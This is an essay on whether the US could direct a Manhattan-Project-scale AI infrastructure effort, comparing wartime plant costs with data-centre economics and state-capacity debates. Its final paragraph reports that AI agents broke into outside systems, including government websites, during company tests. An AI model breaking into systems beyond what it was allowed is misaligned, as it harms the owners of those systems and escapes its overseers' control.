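# Could the United States Mount a State-Directed AI Infrastructure Project on the Scale of the Manhattan Project?

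## The wartime bomb project and today's AI build-out

The Manhattan Project was the American programme of 1942 to 1946 that built the first atomic bombs and the industry to make them. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it, private companies did most of the building, and the federal government paid for the work and owned the plants. People who think the United States needs far more computing power for artificial intelligence now ask whether the government could direct a similar effort to build AI infrastructure, meaning the data centres, chips, power plants and power lines that companies use to train and run AI models.

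Whether the United States could mount a state-directed AI infrastructure project on the scale of the Manhattan Project is a question about state capacity, meaning a government's ability to do what it has decided to do. Most of the money in both the bomb project and the AI build-out has gone into heavy plant and equipment. Popular accounts make the question harder to answer because they usually present the bomb as a triumph of physicists and AI as a kind of software.

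### The bomb project as an engineering job

The first federal money for uranium research, in February 1940, was $6,000. For the next two years the work stayed mostly in university laboratories. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official Department of Energy history, describes how the civilian science office in charge of the research handed procurement, engineering design and site selection to the Corps of Engineers in mid-1942. It did so because the next step was to build factories, and the Corps had the construction expertise.

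The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942. On 17 September it put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who oversaw the construction of the Pentagon, in charge. Within two days Groves moved to buy a site in Tennessee that a more cautious predecessor had put off buying until further study. President Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December 1942. American aircraft dropped the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki a little over thirty-one months later, in August 1945.

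Most of the Manhattan Project's work took place at three sites. Oak Ridge, 59,000 acres of ridges and farmland in Tennessee, enriched uranium. Hanford, nearly half a million acres beside the Columbia River in Washington State, produced plutonium. Physicists under Robert Oppenheimer designed the weapons at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

A bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium, and in 1942 nobody had made a useful quantity of either. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and about one per cent heavier, so chemistry cannot separate the two and engineers have to exploit the small difference in weight. In the spring of 1942 there were four candidate processes:

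- Electromagnetic separation sends a stream of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms bend more and land in a different collector.
- Gaseous diffusion pushes a uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. One pass achieves very little, so a plant needs thousands of them in series.
- A centrifuge spins the gas and draws the lighter part from near the centre.
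- A nuclear reactor, then called a pile, turns some uranium-238 into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it.

On 23 May 1942 the scientific committee recommended pushing all four methods towards production, since it could not pick a front-runner and did not want to drop the one that might have worked. Groves made the same argument to the Chicago reactor scientists in October, telling them that a wrong decision was better than none and that time was worth more than money. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Building the Bomb* (2014) says Groves ordered every possible method at once. That is slightly overstated, because in November the project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing in trial runs. They sent the other three methods straight to full scale, although normal practice was to build a pilot plant first. Only the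 plutonium route got one, a small trial reactor and separation plant at Oak Ridge.

The gamble led to delays and a large cost overrun. At Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, magnet coils shorted out in late 1943 and Groves had to shut down the first production unit. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, had worse problems. According to OSTI's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, a history page from the DOE's technical information office, construction began at the end of May 1943, before anyone had developed a working barrier. The builders started with the power station, partly because the government could sell it to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company, if the process failed. The barrier problem was not close to fully solved until late 1944. K-25 began producing in February 1945 and ultimately cost about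 $500 million, against an estimate of $100 million.

With both plants in trouble, Groves added a fifth process in the summer of 1944, a thermal diffusion plant that used steam from the K-25 power station, and gave the contractor ninety days to get it running. The three uranium plants ended up working in sequence, with the thermal plant enriching the uranium slightly, K-25 taking it to about 20% uranium-235, and Y-12 finishing it. The Hiroshima bomb used that uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium from Hanford. If the committee had backed only one process in May 1942, it might well have chosen the wrong one.

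### Where the money went

The figures below are from the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) and cover the cost of each part of the project to the end of 1945. "Plant" most plausibly means construction and other one-off purchases rather than day-to-day running costs, though Wellerstein notes that the original compilers did not define it.

| Part of the project | Spending ($ million) | Share of total | Portion spent on plant |
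|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all plants | 1,188 | 63% | 74% |
| – K-25 (gaseous diffusion) | 512 | 27% | 89% |
| – Y-12 (electromagnetic) | 478 | 25% | 63% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Raw and special materials | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

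Oak Ridge and Hanford together took five dollars in every six. K-25 alone cost nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos, the site that dominates most tellings of the story. The 73% for plant is probably a little high, since it includes nine-tenths of the research budget, which can hardly all have been buildings and machines. Take research out of the plant column altogether and plant still accounts for about 70% of all spending. (Gosling gives a larger total, about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, but the difference does not disturb the proportions.)

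Wellerstein concludes that the project was more a feat of industrial production than of laboratory science, and the accounts support this. Oppenheimer told Congress much the same in 1945, saying that the bomb could not have been built without scientists but that they would not have produced it alone. Wellerstein explains Germany's failure the same way. German physicists understood a fair amount about fission, but Germany never came close to turning that understanding into an industry.

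The Manhattan Project assembled brilliant people, but its rarer achievement was to choose sites, place thousands of orders, and build several very large factories at once while the designs were still changing. Anyone hoping to repeat the project would need to focus more on that industrial work than on recruiting talent.

### What an AI data centre consists of

*What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these facilities, describes an AI data centre as a group of buildings full of computers for training and running AI systems. The computers supply compute, the amount of calculation available to a model, measured in floating-point operations. The basic unit of a data centre is the rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall. A standard current rack from the chip company Nvidia holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips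 that do most of the calculation.

Designers pack the chips tightly so that data can move between them quickly. One rack therefore draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes and roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so pumps push liquid coolant through metal plates fixed to the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, and large chillers outside the building release the heat into the air. The site also has substations, high-voltage connections, emergency diesel generators and often a gas-fired power plant.

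Builders measure the largest sites in gigawatts. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, enough to power roughly a million American homes. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a study for the Brookings Institution, estimates what a 200-megawatt campus would contain and cost. About 167 megawatts reach the computing equipment, enough for some 1,170 racks, and most of the rest goes to cooling. The campus costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. At five times the size, a gigawatt campus would hold around 420,000 GPUs and cost $41 billion.

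These prices are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the cost nearer $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, or $44 billion per gigawatt of power that reaches the servers. In both sources, about two-thirds of the money buys computing equipment. Groves spent most of his money on plants that the project had to design and build itself, whereas a campus builder spends most of the budget on finished machines from a few suppliers. A government that took over only the construction, the part closest to what the Corps of Engineers did in 1943, would take on about a third of the cost and would still have to get the chips.

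Gigawatt campuses already exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these estimates for early November, counting only the power available to computing equipment:

- New Carlisle, in Indiana: about 1,037 megawatts.
- Colossus 2, in Tennessee: about 946 megawatts.
- Abilene, in Texas: about 824 megawatts.

Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach a capacity of about 2,263 megawatts in 2028 if construction keeps to plan. San Diego, by comparison, uses about 800 megawatts on average. Average consumption at a data center is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. The campus capacities are estimated from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of the estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They exclude cooling and other overheads, which would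 add roughly 20–40%.

### Who builds and owns the campuses

Private companies build, own and use these data centers, often splitting the roles among several firms. Abilene belongs to Stargate, a $500 billion venture of the AI developer OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment firm SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes each company's role at Stargate's seven American sites. At Abilene, a developer called Crusoe put up the buildings, Oracle owns the computers, and OpenAI runs its models on them. Other developers are building most of the remaining sites. Amazon owns the New Carlisle data center and Anthropic, another AI developer, uses it, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*.

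The company whose name is on a project may own only a minority of it. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% of Hyperion, Meta's $27 billion campus. Meta owns the other 20%, runs the campus and pays rent on it, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025).

The sums are very large. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to put more than $720 billion into capital investment in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier, as Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, reports. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, breaks the companies' guidance down:

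- Amazon: $220 billion.
- Google: $195–205 billion.
- Microsoft: $170 billion.
- Meta: $135–145 billion.

These are whole-company budgets, so some of the money is spent outside AI or outside the United States. Van Nieuwerburgh adds Oracle and finds that the five companies' investment will for the first time exceed the cash their operations bring in, so they increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private lenders. Their spending therefore depends on outside investors' continued confidence, a constraint Groves did not have while the White House backed the project.

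### Four senses of "comparable"

People who call an AI project "comparable to the Manhattan Project" may mean any of four things, and in practice a project can be comparable in one sense but not in another.

- Share of national income: a year's spending divided by that year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces.
- Speed: the time from the decision to go ahead until the plant works at full scale.
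- State direction and ownership: whether the government sets the goal, pays, decides who builds what, and owns or controls the result. A project that meets this description is state-directed even if companies do all the work.
- Technical novelty: how much of the design remains unproven when construction starts.

Private AI investment has already exceeded the cost of the Manhattan Project in dollars, and it is projected to exceed it as a share of GDP. Wellerstein puts the bomb project's cost at about $30 billion in 2012 prices. Adjusted for inflation since then, that is roughly the price of one gigawatt campus, and private companies have already spent several times as much. Share of GDP is a more demanding measure because the economy has grown so much since the war. The Manhattan Project took well under 1% of GDP in any year, while Van Nieuwerburgh projects that AI investment will average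 3.6% a year from 2025 to 2032. That projection assumes that companies finish 183 GW by 2032, and a good part of that may never be built.

The two projects look more evenly matched on speed. Construction at Abilene began in the second quarter of 2024, and by November 2026 the campus had most of its planned capacity. That is about as long as the interval from Roosevelt's approval to Hiroshima. Across the sites in Epoch AI's 2025 survey, the time from breaking ground to a full gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, though the 1-year figure was a company's own projection for Colossus 2.

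However, the two timelines have different starting points. Data centre figures usually count from the start of construction, after developers have found the land, power and money. The wartime figure counts from Roosevelt's approval, which came before most of the design work and before the Army had chosen Hanford. It also covers an entire industry, while the Abilene figure covers one campus. A fair test of a national AI project's speed would count from the order to proceed and include all the campuses and their power supply.

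The two cases have almost nothing in common when it comes to state direction. The Army chose the wartime sites, and the government owned what its contractors built there. DuPont, which built Hanford, worked for its costs plus one dollar and gave up its patents. In contrast, no federal official decided whether Stargate's Abilene site should be built or what it would be used for. The companies behind Stargate reviewed more than 300 proposals from over 30 states and picked the locations themselves, according to OpenAI's *Five new Stargate sites*.

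Groves also had secrecy, which Gosling treats as a decisive advantage because it let the project's leaders make decisions with little regard for peacetime politics. A federal AI project could not count on that. Epoch AI calls the Manhattan analogy "somewhat inapt" because construction involves thousands of people from many firms, and rows of giant chillers are visible in satellite photographs. A government could keep secret what it ran on the machines, but it could hardly hide the campus from neighbours, courts and Congress.

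The wartime project was most extreme in its technical novelty. When Groves approached DuPont about plutonium in the autumn of 1942, the company pointed out that nobody yet knew whether a chain reaction would work. Chemists had isolated plutonium only in microscopic amounts, and the separation plant had to scale up their laboratory process about a billionfold. Data centres involve nothing that untested. The racks are commercial products, liquid cooling works, and a company can build each data centre to much the same plan as the last. The scale is somewhat new, since the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But that growth mostly requires more of what engineers already know how to make.

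Low novelty makes the job easier but weakens the case for copying Groves's methods. Running several processes at once made sense when any of them might fail. A campus builder has little doubt that the machines will run. The doubts Van Nieuwerburgh lists are mostly commercial, such as whether demand for AI will hold up and how soon newer chips will make the present ones obsolete. Building a second kind of data centre would not resolve them. Low novelty also makes Abilene's speed somewhat less impressive, because its builders did not have to wait, as K-25's did, for someone to invent the central component.

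The private build-out takes a larger share of national income than the Manhattan Project did and builds a single site at roughly the same speed, but it is far less novel and far less state-directed. If the government bought a one-gigawatt campus and ran it as a federal laboratory, the project would be fully state-directed and might be quick, but its $41 billion cost would be only about 0.1% of a year's national income. If the government instead subsidized a hundred gigawatts that companies were already planning, the spending could easily exceed the Manhattan Project's share of national income, but officials would decide almost nothing about what got built. Neither approach would require the government to direct and pay for the work on a national scale, against a deadline, as it did in 1943.

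## The view that the capacity has been lost

Many writers think Washington could no longer direct and pay for work on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The best-known version of this view is a joke by Peter Thiel, the founding chief executive of PayPal. He wrote in his October 2011 *National Review* essay *The End of the Future* that today "a letter from Einstein would get lost in the White House mail room". He meant the August 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible.

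Thiel is a libertarian, but he accepts that the state can push science forward, citing the bomb and the Apollo moon programme as proof. He complained that most present leaders are not engineers or scientists and do not listen to people who are. He also knew of no politician in either party who would make serious cuts to the welfare state to pay for major engineering projects. He concluded that the bomb project would not get started today, and that if it did, nobody could finish it in three years. When he repeated the joke the next year, in Newsweek's *The Pessimistic Billionaire*, he added that most fields outside technology and finance were "being regulated to death".

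The part about attention is out of date, at least for AI. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order for the Genesis Mission, a national campaign to use AI in science. The order's opening section calls the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", as Zhang (2025) points out in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*. It is harder to say whether the government could still carry out such a project, and Thiel asserts his answer more than he argues for it. Other writers do argue for it, and they give four rather different explanations for the loss of capacity.

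### Too many people can say no

Marc Dunkelman, a fellow at Brown University who wrote *Why Nothing Works*, began with a puzzle about New York. In the 1950s the city's great builder, Robert Moses, drove an expressway through a working-class part of the Bronx even though the mayor, the borough and the residents all objected. Half a century later, nearly everyone wanted a better Penn Station, the busiest transit hub in the Western Hemisphere, but no agency could build one.

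Dunkelman told Stern, an editor at the magazine *Commonweal*, in April 2026 that the cause was a change of mind among progressives. Until the 1960s they trusted big agencies with big decisions. Then writers exposed how Moses, the Nixon administration and others had used their power, and reformers tried to give ordinary people ways to stop such officials. They added environmental reviews, historic-preservation checks and public hearings until no single official could weigh the objections and decide. He said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2025) that "almost any objection stops everything cold".

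Dunkelman contrasts the present with the Tennessee Valley Authority in the 1930s. David Lilienthal, who effectively ran it, decided where the dams would go, flooded parts of the valley and put up the power lines, all without impact statements or public comment. Groves acquired Oak Ridge, also in Tennessee, in much the same way. A recent power line from Quebec through Maine took ten years, though Dunkelman describes it as "just some wire and sticks".

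The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson make a similar diagnosis in *Abundance*. Econlib, an economics site, reviewed the two books together and found the same argument in both, that America has made building too difficult and that easing the rules could bring a new wave of growth. Critics on the left object that this diagnosis lets companies escape blame. They attribute the slump in homebuilding, for instance, to the 2008 crash, which left the industry smaller, more concentrated and more cautious. Dunkelman grants that there are bad actors but thinks a government that cannot reach decisions cannot police them either.

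Dunkelman separates projects on one owner's land from railways and transmission lines, which need many owners to agree or give up property. By that logic, an AI data centre should be fairly easy to build, but the transmission lines that supply it should be hard. Consistent with this, Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that America has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to get it where they need it.

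The buildings have proved vulnerable too. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, cites a count of some 75 projects, worth an estimated $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. The count combines blocked projects with delayed ones, so it is hard to know how much construction the country lost. Abilene also went up quickly under the same laws, so "stops everything cold" is too strong. But a private company that meets resistance in one county can try another, as the Stargate partners could with 300 proposals, while a government that needed a hundred gigawatts by a fixed date might run out of willing counties.

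### Lawyers in place of engineers

Dan Wang, an analyst of China, blames the kind of people in charge. In his book *Breakneck* he calls China an engineering state that cannot stop building, and America a "lawyerly society" that blocks whatever it can. A second Econlib review cites his evidence that all nine members of China's top leadership committee in 2002 had trained as engineers, and that since 1980 the country has built highways totaling twice the length of America's system. Wang does not recommend copying China. *Empire of Engineers* (Wang, 2025), an extract from the book, also discusses the harm to people caused by government by engineers.

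Wang counts the Manhattan Project and Apollo among the achievements of an earlier American engineering state, according to The Strategist's *A tale of American lawyers and Chinese engineers*.

One difficulty for Wang's argument is that Roosevelt was a lawyer, as was Abraham Lincoln, under whom work on the transcontinental railroad began. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, raises both cases and complains that Wang never establishes when the country changed from one type to the other. Lilienthal, the hero of Dunkelman's story, was also a lawyer. Project Syndicate's *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China’s Rise* (2025) calls the contrast a false dichotomy because American capitalism depends on law, and adds that commentators told the same story about Japan forty years ago.

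These objections seriously undercut the simple version of Wang's thesis, but a weaker version survives. The important factors seem to be whom a president appoints and how much the law lets those appointees do. Although Roosevelt was a lawyer, the bomb project put engineers in charge of the engineering. Eger Murphree, a chemical engineer from Standard Oil, oversaw the early plant studies, and Groves later took charge.

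Wang's account leads to nearly the same forecast for AI infrastructure as Dunkelman's, in which people who can challenge power plants and power lines hold them up. But the two accounts imply different remedies. If Wang is right, trimming the procedures would not be enough, because officials who think like lawyers would keep writing new ones.

### Expertise that the government no longer has

Jennifer Pahlka, who wrote *Recoding America*, focuses more on the people who have to carry out policy. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024), she says diminished state capacity underlies failures from the Covid response to the inability to build green infrastructure. Kabaservice (2023), in *How government can succeed in the digital age, with Jennifer Pahlka*, summarises her explanation as a political culture that values making policy over implementing it.

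Pahlka argues that leaders thought of computers as tools, and of tools as things you buy, so the government developed elaborate procedures for purchasing digital technology when it should have been hiring people who understood it. In her congressional testimony, *Harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience*, she observed that procurement is now about as specialised and mysterious to an outsider as the inside of an AI model. Her point is that government plainly can build expertise but chose the wrong subject.

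Old rules then take up the remaining staff's time. ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*, an interview with Pahlka, mentions 7,119 pages of New Jersey regulations on unemployment insurance alone. Even obvious fixes to the rules are hard to make because nearly every bad rule benefits somebody.

Construction agencies have the same problem. Palladium's *Why America Can't Build* (2022) reports that California had ten employees overseeing its high-speed rail project when it began to speed up the work. One of Dunkelman's own examples also fits Pahlka's explanation better than his. Congress provided $7.5 billion for electric-car chargers, and three years later 58 had been built. Dunkelman writes that the federal government had no workforce to install them and passed the money to states that had never done anything similar. The states then had to find contractors, get federal approval for sites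 and negotiate with utilities, and hardly any of the delay came from people objecting.

Such agencies would be weak customers if they ran a federal AI project. Officials could hold a lawful competition for a gigawatt campus, but they would struggle to tell whether the winning design was good or whether to wait for the next generation of chips. Those judgments matter a great deal because most of the money goes on computing equipment. The Army of 1942 also relied heavily on contractors, but the Corps of Engineers knew enough about construction to supervise them.

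For a state-directed project, the government's lack of experienced engineers may be a more serious obstacle than the veto points. Congress can exempt a project from a procedure in a single vote, but assembling an experienced team takes years unless the government can borrow one from industry.

### Skill that fades without practice

The fourth explanation concerns the whole country's workforce. Wang uses "process knowledge" to mean what people learn by making things and cannot fully write down. The Econlib review of *Breakneck* compares this knowledge to capital because it makes workers more productive and a country more competitive. If that is right, a country that stops building stops renewing this knowledge, and money alone will not restore it quickly.

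Hot Air's *The Two-Front Illusion* (2025) makes a similar argument about war. It argues that the mobilisation of the early 1940s depended on an industrial structure, a body of law and a supply system that no longer exist, and that national will cannot replace them. A new mobilisation would therefore be slower and more brittle unless the country rebuilt them first.

If this view is right, a crash AI programme would start badly however much the government spent, with the first plants late and later ones better. The view is least convincing for data centres, because crews already build them regularly, although for private firms. Lost skill would do more harm when building power plants and transmission lines.

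The Washington Examiner's *The AI boom is about to meet America’s old-fashioned infrastructure bust* reported in June 2026 that 30–50% of the AI facilities due to open that year were already stalling. The article blames power, water and permits. The delays are consistent with a loss of skill, but a wait of several years for a grid connection could just as easily come from slow paperwork or a shortage of equipment. The stalled projects therefore don't establish which of the four explanations is right.

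### From owner to tenant

In his *South China Morning Post* essay on the Genesis Mission, Zhang accuses Washington of giving up control as well as competence. He writes that America has gone "from a sovereign owner to a mere tenant", and contrasts this with the wartime government's control of land, agenda and patents. He says the Genesis order requires the energy secretary to secure access to other people's proprietary data and look for resources that industry partners might provide. He also counts six uses of the phrase "subject to available appropriations" and calls the mission an unfunded mandate.

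Zhang is right that private companies own the machines. Amazon, for example, has pledged up to $50 billion for AI and supercomputing infrastructure to serve government customers, who will presumably pay to use it.

His inference from ownership to capacity is weaker. Executive orders routinely mention appropriations because a president cannot appropriate money himself. A government may also rent because renting is quicker or cheaper, which tells us little about whether it could build. The wartime state did not begin as the owner either. Gosling notes that private foundations paid for most of the university research on uranium in 1939 and 1940. Washington took control of the field over the next three years by paying for it.

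The government would have a harder time doing the same today, because it would be dealing with some of the richest companies in the world rather than the university laboratories that wanted its money in 1940. These companies already have the plants, the staff and plenty of other customers.

### How quick was Roosevelt's government?

The main historical reply to Thiel is that the government was not quick in 1939 either. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of Roosevelt, delivered Einstein's letter in person rather than through the mail room on 11 October 1939. He had waited about two months to see the president. The Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter* describes Roosevelt as noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money. Sachs won him over at breakfast the next morning.

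Very little followed. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee, which obtained the $6,000 for research and did not meet again until late April 1940. The Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* says the committee's members were willing to go ahead only on a small scale, "a step or two at a time". Two expert reviews in the summer of 1941 still gave Vannevar Bush, who by then led the government's war research, no assurance that uranium would be useful in the war.

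The push came from Britain, where the MAUD Committee estimated in July 1941 that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, almost two years after Sachs's visit. Even then Roosevelt authorised only research and development. Bush sent him a further report in late November, and the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* dates his reply to 19 January 1942, after Pearl Harbor.

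Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. The Nuclear Museum calls it vital because Roosevelt quickly set up the committee. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the outcome would have been very different without it, since the committee had concluded by early 1941 that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. Wellerstein's argument is stronger, but the two-year delay happened either way.

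The reply therefore refutes the mail-room joke. Thiel's "three years" also looks less impressive, because it leaves out the slow start. The bomb took six years from Einstein's letter to Hiroshima. The wartime state also did some things badly once it got going. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* points out that Bush first guessed $400 million, that the project cost about five times that, and that secrecy hid the overruns.

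The reply does not answer the stronger claim that America could no longer build the plants even after deciding to. Roosevelt's government spent the slow years of 1939–41 working out whether a bomb was possible, and it had reason to be unsure. Even Enrico Fermi, who was trying to produce the first chain reaction, thought a bomb unlikely in 1939. When that doubt eased and the country was at war, the Army bought land and built factories at a speed that Dunkelman, Wang and Pahlka all think would be impossible now.

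The history of the Manhattan Project gives one reason for caution about this pessimism, because it shows that a government can look incapable when it is merely undecided. An observer in the spring of 1941 would have seen a hesitant committee with little money, and might well have concluded that Washington could not carry out a vast secret industrial project. Eighteen months later the project was under way. But the government of 1941 did not have to undo fifty years of procedural law, and it had spent the previous decade building dams.

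## The view that the capacity exists and awaits a decision

People who expect a state-directed AI project draw a more hopeful lesson from 1941. They think Roosevelt's government already had most of what it needed, and that the change came when the president and his advisers became alarmed and decided to act. Builders today complain of shortages of chips, grid connections and permits, but a shortage often means that someone else has priority, and a government can change priorities in an emergency.

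The bomb project supports this up to a point. Within days of taking charge, Groves persuaded the War Production Board, which rationed scarce materials, to let him use its top priority rating. Copper was so short that the project wound Y-12's magnets with silver instead, borrowing more than 14,000 tons from the Treasury. The shortage stopped mattering once the right officials agreed that the bomb came first, even though a lack of copper looks like a physical limit.

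Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to AI in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 online essay *Situational Awareness*. His main evidence is the US response to Covid. In late February 2020 almost nobody in power took the epidemic seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than a tenth of GDP. Aschenbrenner sees the same pattern in the history of the Uranium Committee, and expects the government to respond to AI late and clumsily at first, then on an enormous scale.

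Covid showed that Congress can spend a wartime share of national income in peacetime. However, most of the money went to households and businesses as cheques, loans and benefits, which don't need a site, a contractor or a power line. Vaccine production is a closer parallel. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, a column in the Washington Examiner, proposes copying the federal vaccine programme after a forecasting exercise found a second Manhattan Project "not feasible". The reason given was the current administration's view of the government's role in the economy. That is an unwillingness to act, which a new president or a sudden crisis could change.

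Aschenbrenner argues that the government will decide to act, but he mostly leaves open whether it would do the job well. He says he is not confident that a government project would be competent, and he asks people who study American research institutions to work out how to make it effective.

### Three degrees of state direction

The proposals for an AI Manhattan Project give the state very different jobs. They fall roughly into three degrees:

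- **Coordination:** companies own and build the infrastructure, while the government moves their orders up the queue, clears permits, guards sites and promises to buy.
- **Ownership:** the government pays for the data centres and power plants and owns them, though contractors may run them.
- **Merger:** the government pools the companies' compute, and usually their researchers, in one project.

The best-known official proposal mostly involves coordination, despite its name. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on China, put it first in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The Commission urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every mental task. Specifically, it asked Congress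 to fund AI, cloud and data centre companies and let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with them. It also asked for the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the modern counterpart of the priority Groves obtained.

The recommendation does not specify a lead agency, a site, a budget or who would own what the money bought. Congress has not set up the programme, and the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg observe that the Commission's recommendations "are often not acted upon". The Commission also wanted Congress to consider restricting or banning Chinese transformers and backup batteries that allow remote monitoring. Such limits would make the project harder, because data centre builders need transformers and batteries. Another recommendation was to fund more in-house experts at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which fits Pahlka's complaint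 about missing expertise.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a proposal for the Army. In *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, Jake Kwon, a serving major general, and Benjamin Jensen, a CSIS fellow, suggest that the Army could:

- speed up contracting;
- call up Reserve and National Guard units for short surges of work on data centres and power projects;
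- help protect the sites from spies and hackers;
- train soldiers to weld, wire buildings and operate heavy equipment.

Kwon and Jensen also mention proposals to put privately financed data centres on Army bases. They expect companies to do much of the building, so the Army would have a smaller role than it had under Groves. They do not say how many engineers the Guard and Reserve could supply. Some of those reservists presumably work in construction already, and moving an electrician from one data centre project to another would not add to the workforce.

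*Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a student essay by Pham written after the Genesis Mission order, has a more developed plan for coordination. It proposes a National AGI Consortium to coordinate energy permits, grid connections and shared compute. Companies would match the federal money and hold most of the seats on the board. The consortium could not sell AI products of its own, and Congress would have to renew it every five years. Pham models it partly on SEMATECH, a semiconductor consortium founded in the 1980s. The government contributed about $870 million to SEMATECH over the life of the partnership, which is about 2% of the cost of a one-gigawatt campus.

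Pham's wartime precedent also points to a stronger role for the state than the one he recommends. He stresses that Roosevelt did not nationalise Detroit's carmakers and that business executives helped run the War Production Board. But he also notes that the government financed and owned many of the factories that private companies operated, so wartime mobilisation combined coordination with a great deal of public ownership.

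Two writers argued in 2026 that the government should own AI companies, though neither's main aim was to build faster. An essay on the blog Schneier on Security, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to expropriate the AI companies because he considers them dangerous, and to pay their owners almost nothing.

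Neither plan would necessarily give the government much infrastructure. The two developers often use machines that belong to other companies, as at Abilene and New Carlisle. If the government took over the developers, it would get their models, their contracts and whichever staff chose to stay. To own the machines, it would have to buy out much richer companies or build its own campuses.

In the most far-reaching scenario, the leading developers merge. Aschenbrenner expects them to do so "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the country would go onto a wartime footing to make hundreds of millions of GPUs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a route that would not require nationalisation. The government might use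 the Defense Production Act to claim so much compute that nobody else could train a leading model, though whether it could do so in practice is disputed.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the most detailed design. Harris and Harris spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, intelligence officers and data centre builders. They would put the Department of Energy in charge because it has expertise in infrastructure, security and nuclear non-proliferation. The department would supervise while the AI companies did the work, because most of the energy and security specialists they interviewed, including some in government, thought officials would run such a project badly day to day.

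Under Harris and Harris's plan, private investors would also provide most of the money and, in return, keep a share of the revenue from whatever the project could safely sell. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget, and the four biggest spenders now plan more than twice that. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the AI. Harris and Harris ask Congress for funds that do not expire at the end of the year, so that budget disputes could not freeze the work.

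This is a sensible answer to the government's lack of expertise, but it concedes a good deal to the pessimists and gives up much of what made the Manhattan Project state-directed. Groves could pay for three uranium processes at once without showing that any of them would make a profit. A project that relied on investors would have to keep them interested, and they might balk at secure campuses that nobody could rent out.

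### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027 and some form of government project to begin by 2027 or 2028, so the period his forecast covers has not ended. He was right about some of the earlier steps. He thought frightening demonstrations, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems, would alarm officials. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 companies were disclosing that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests, including government websites.

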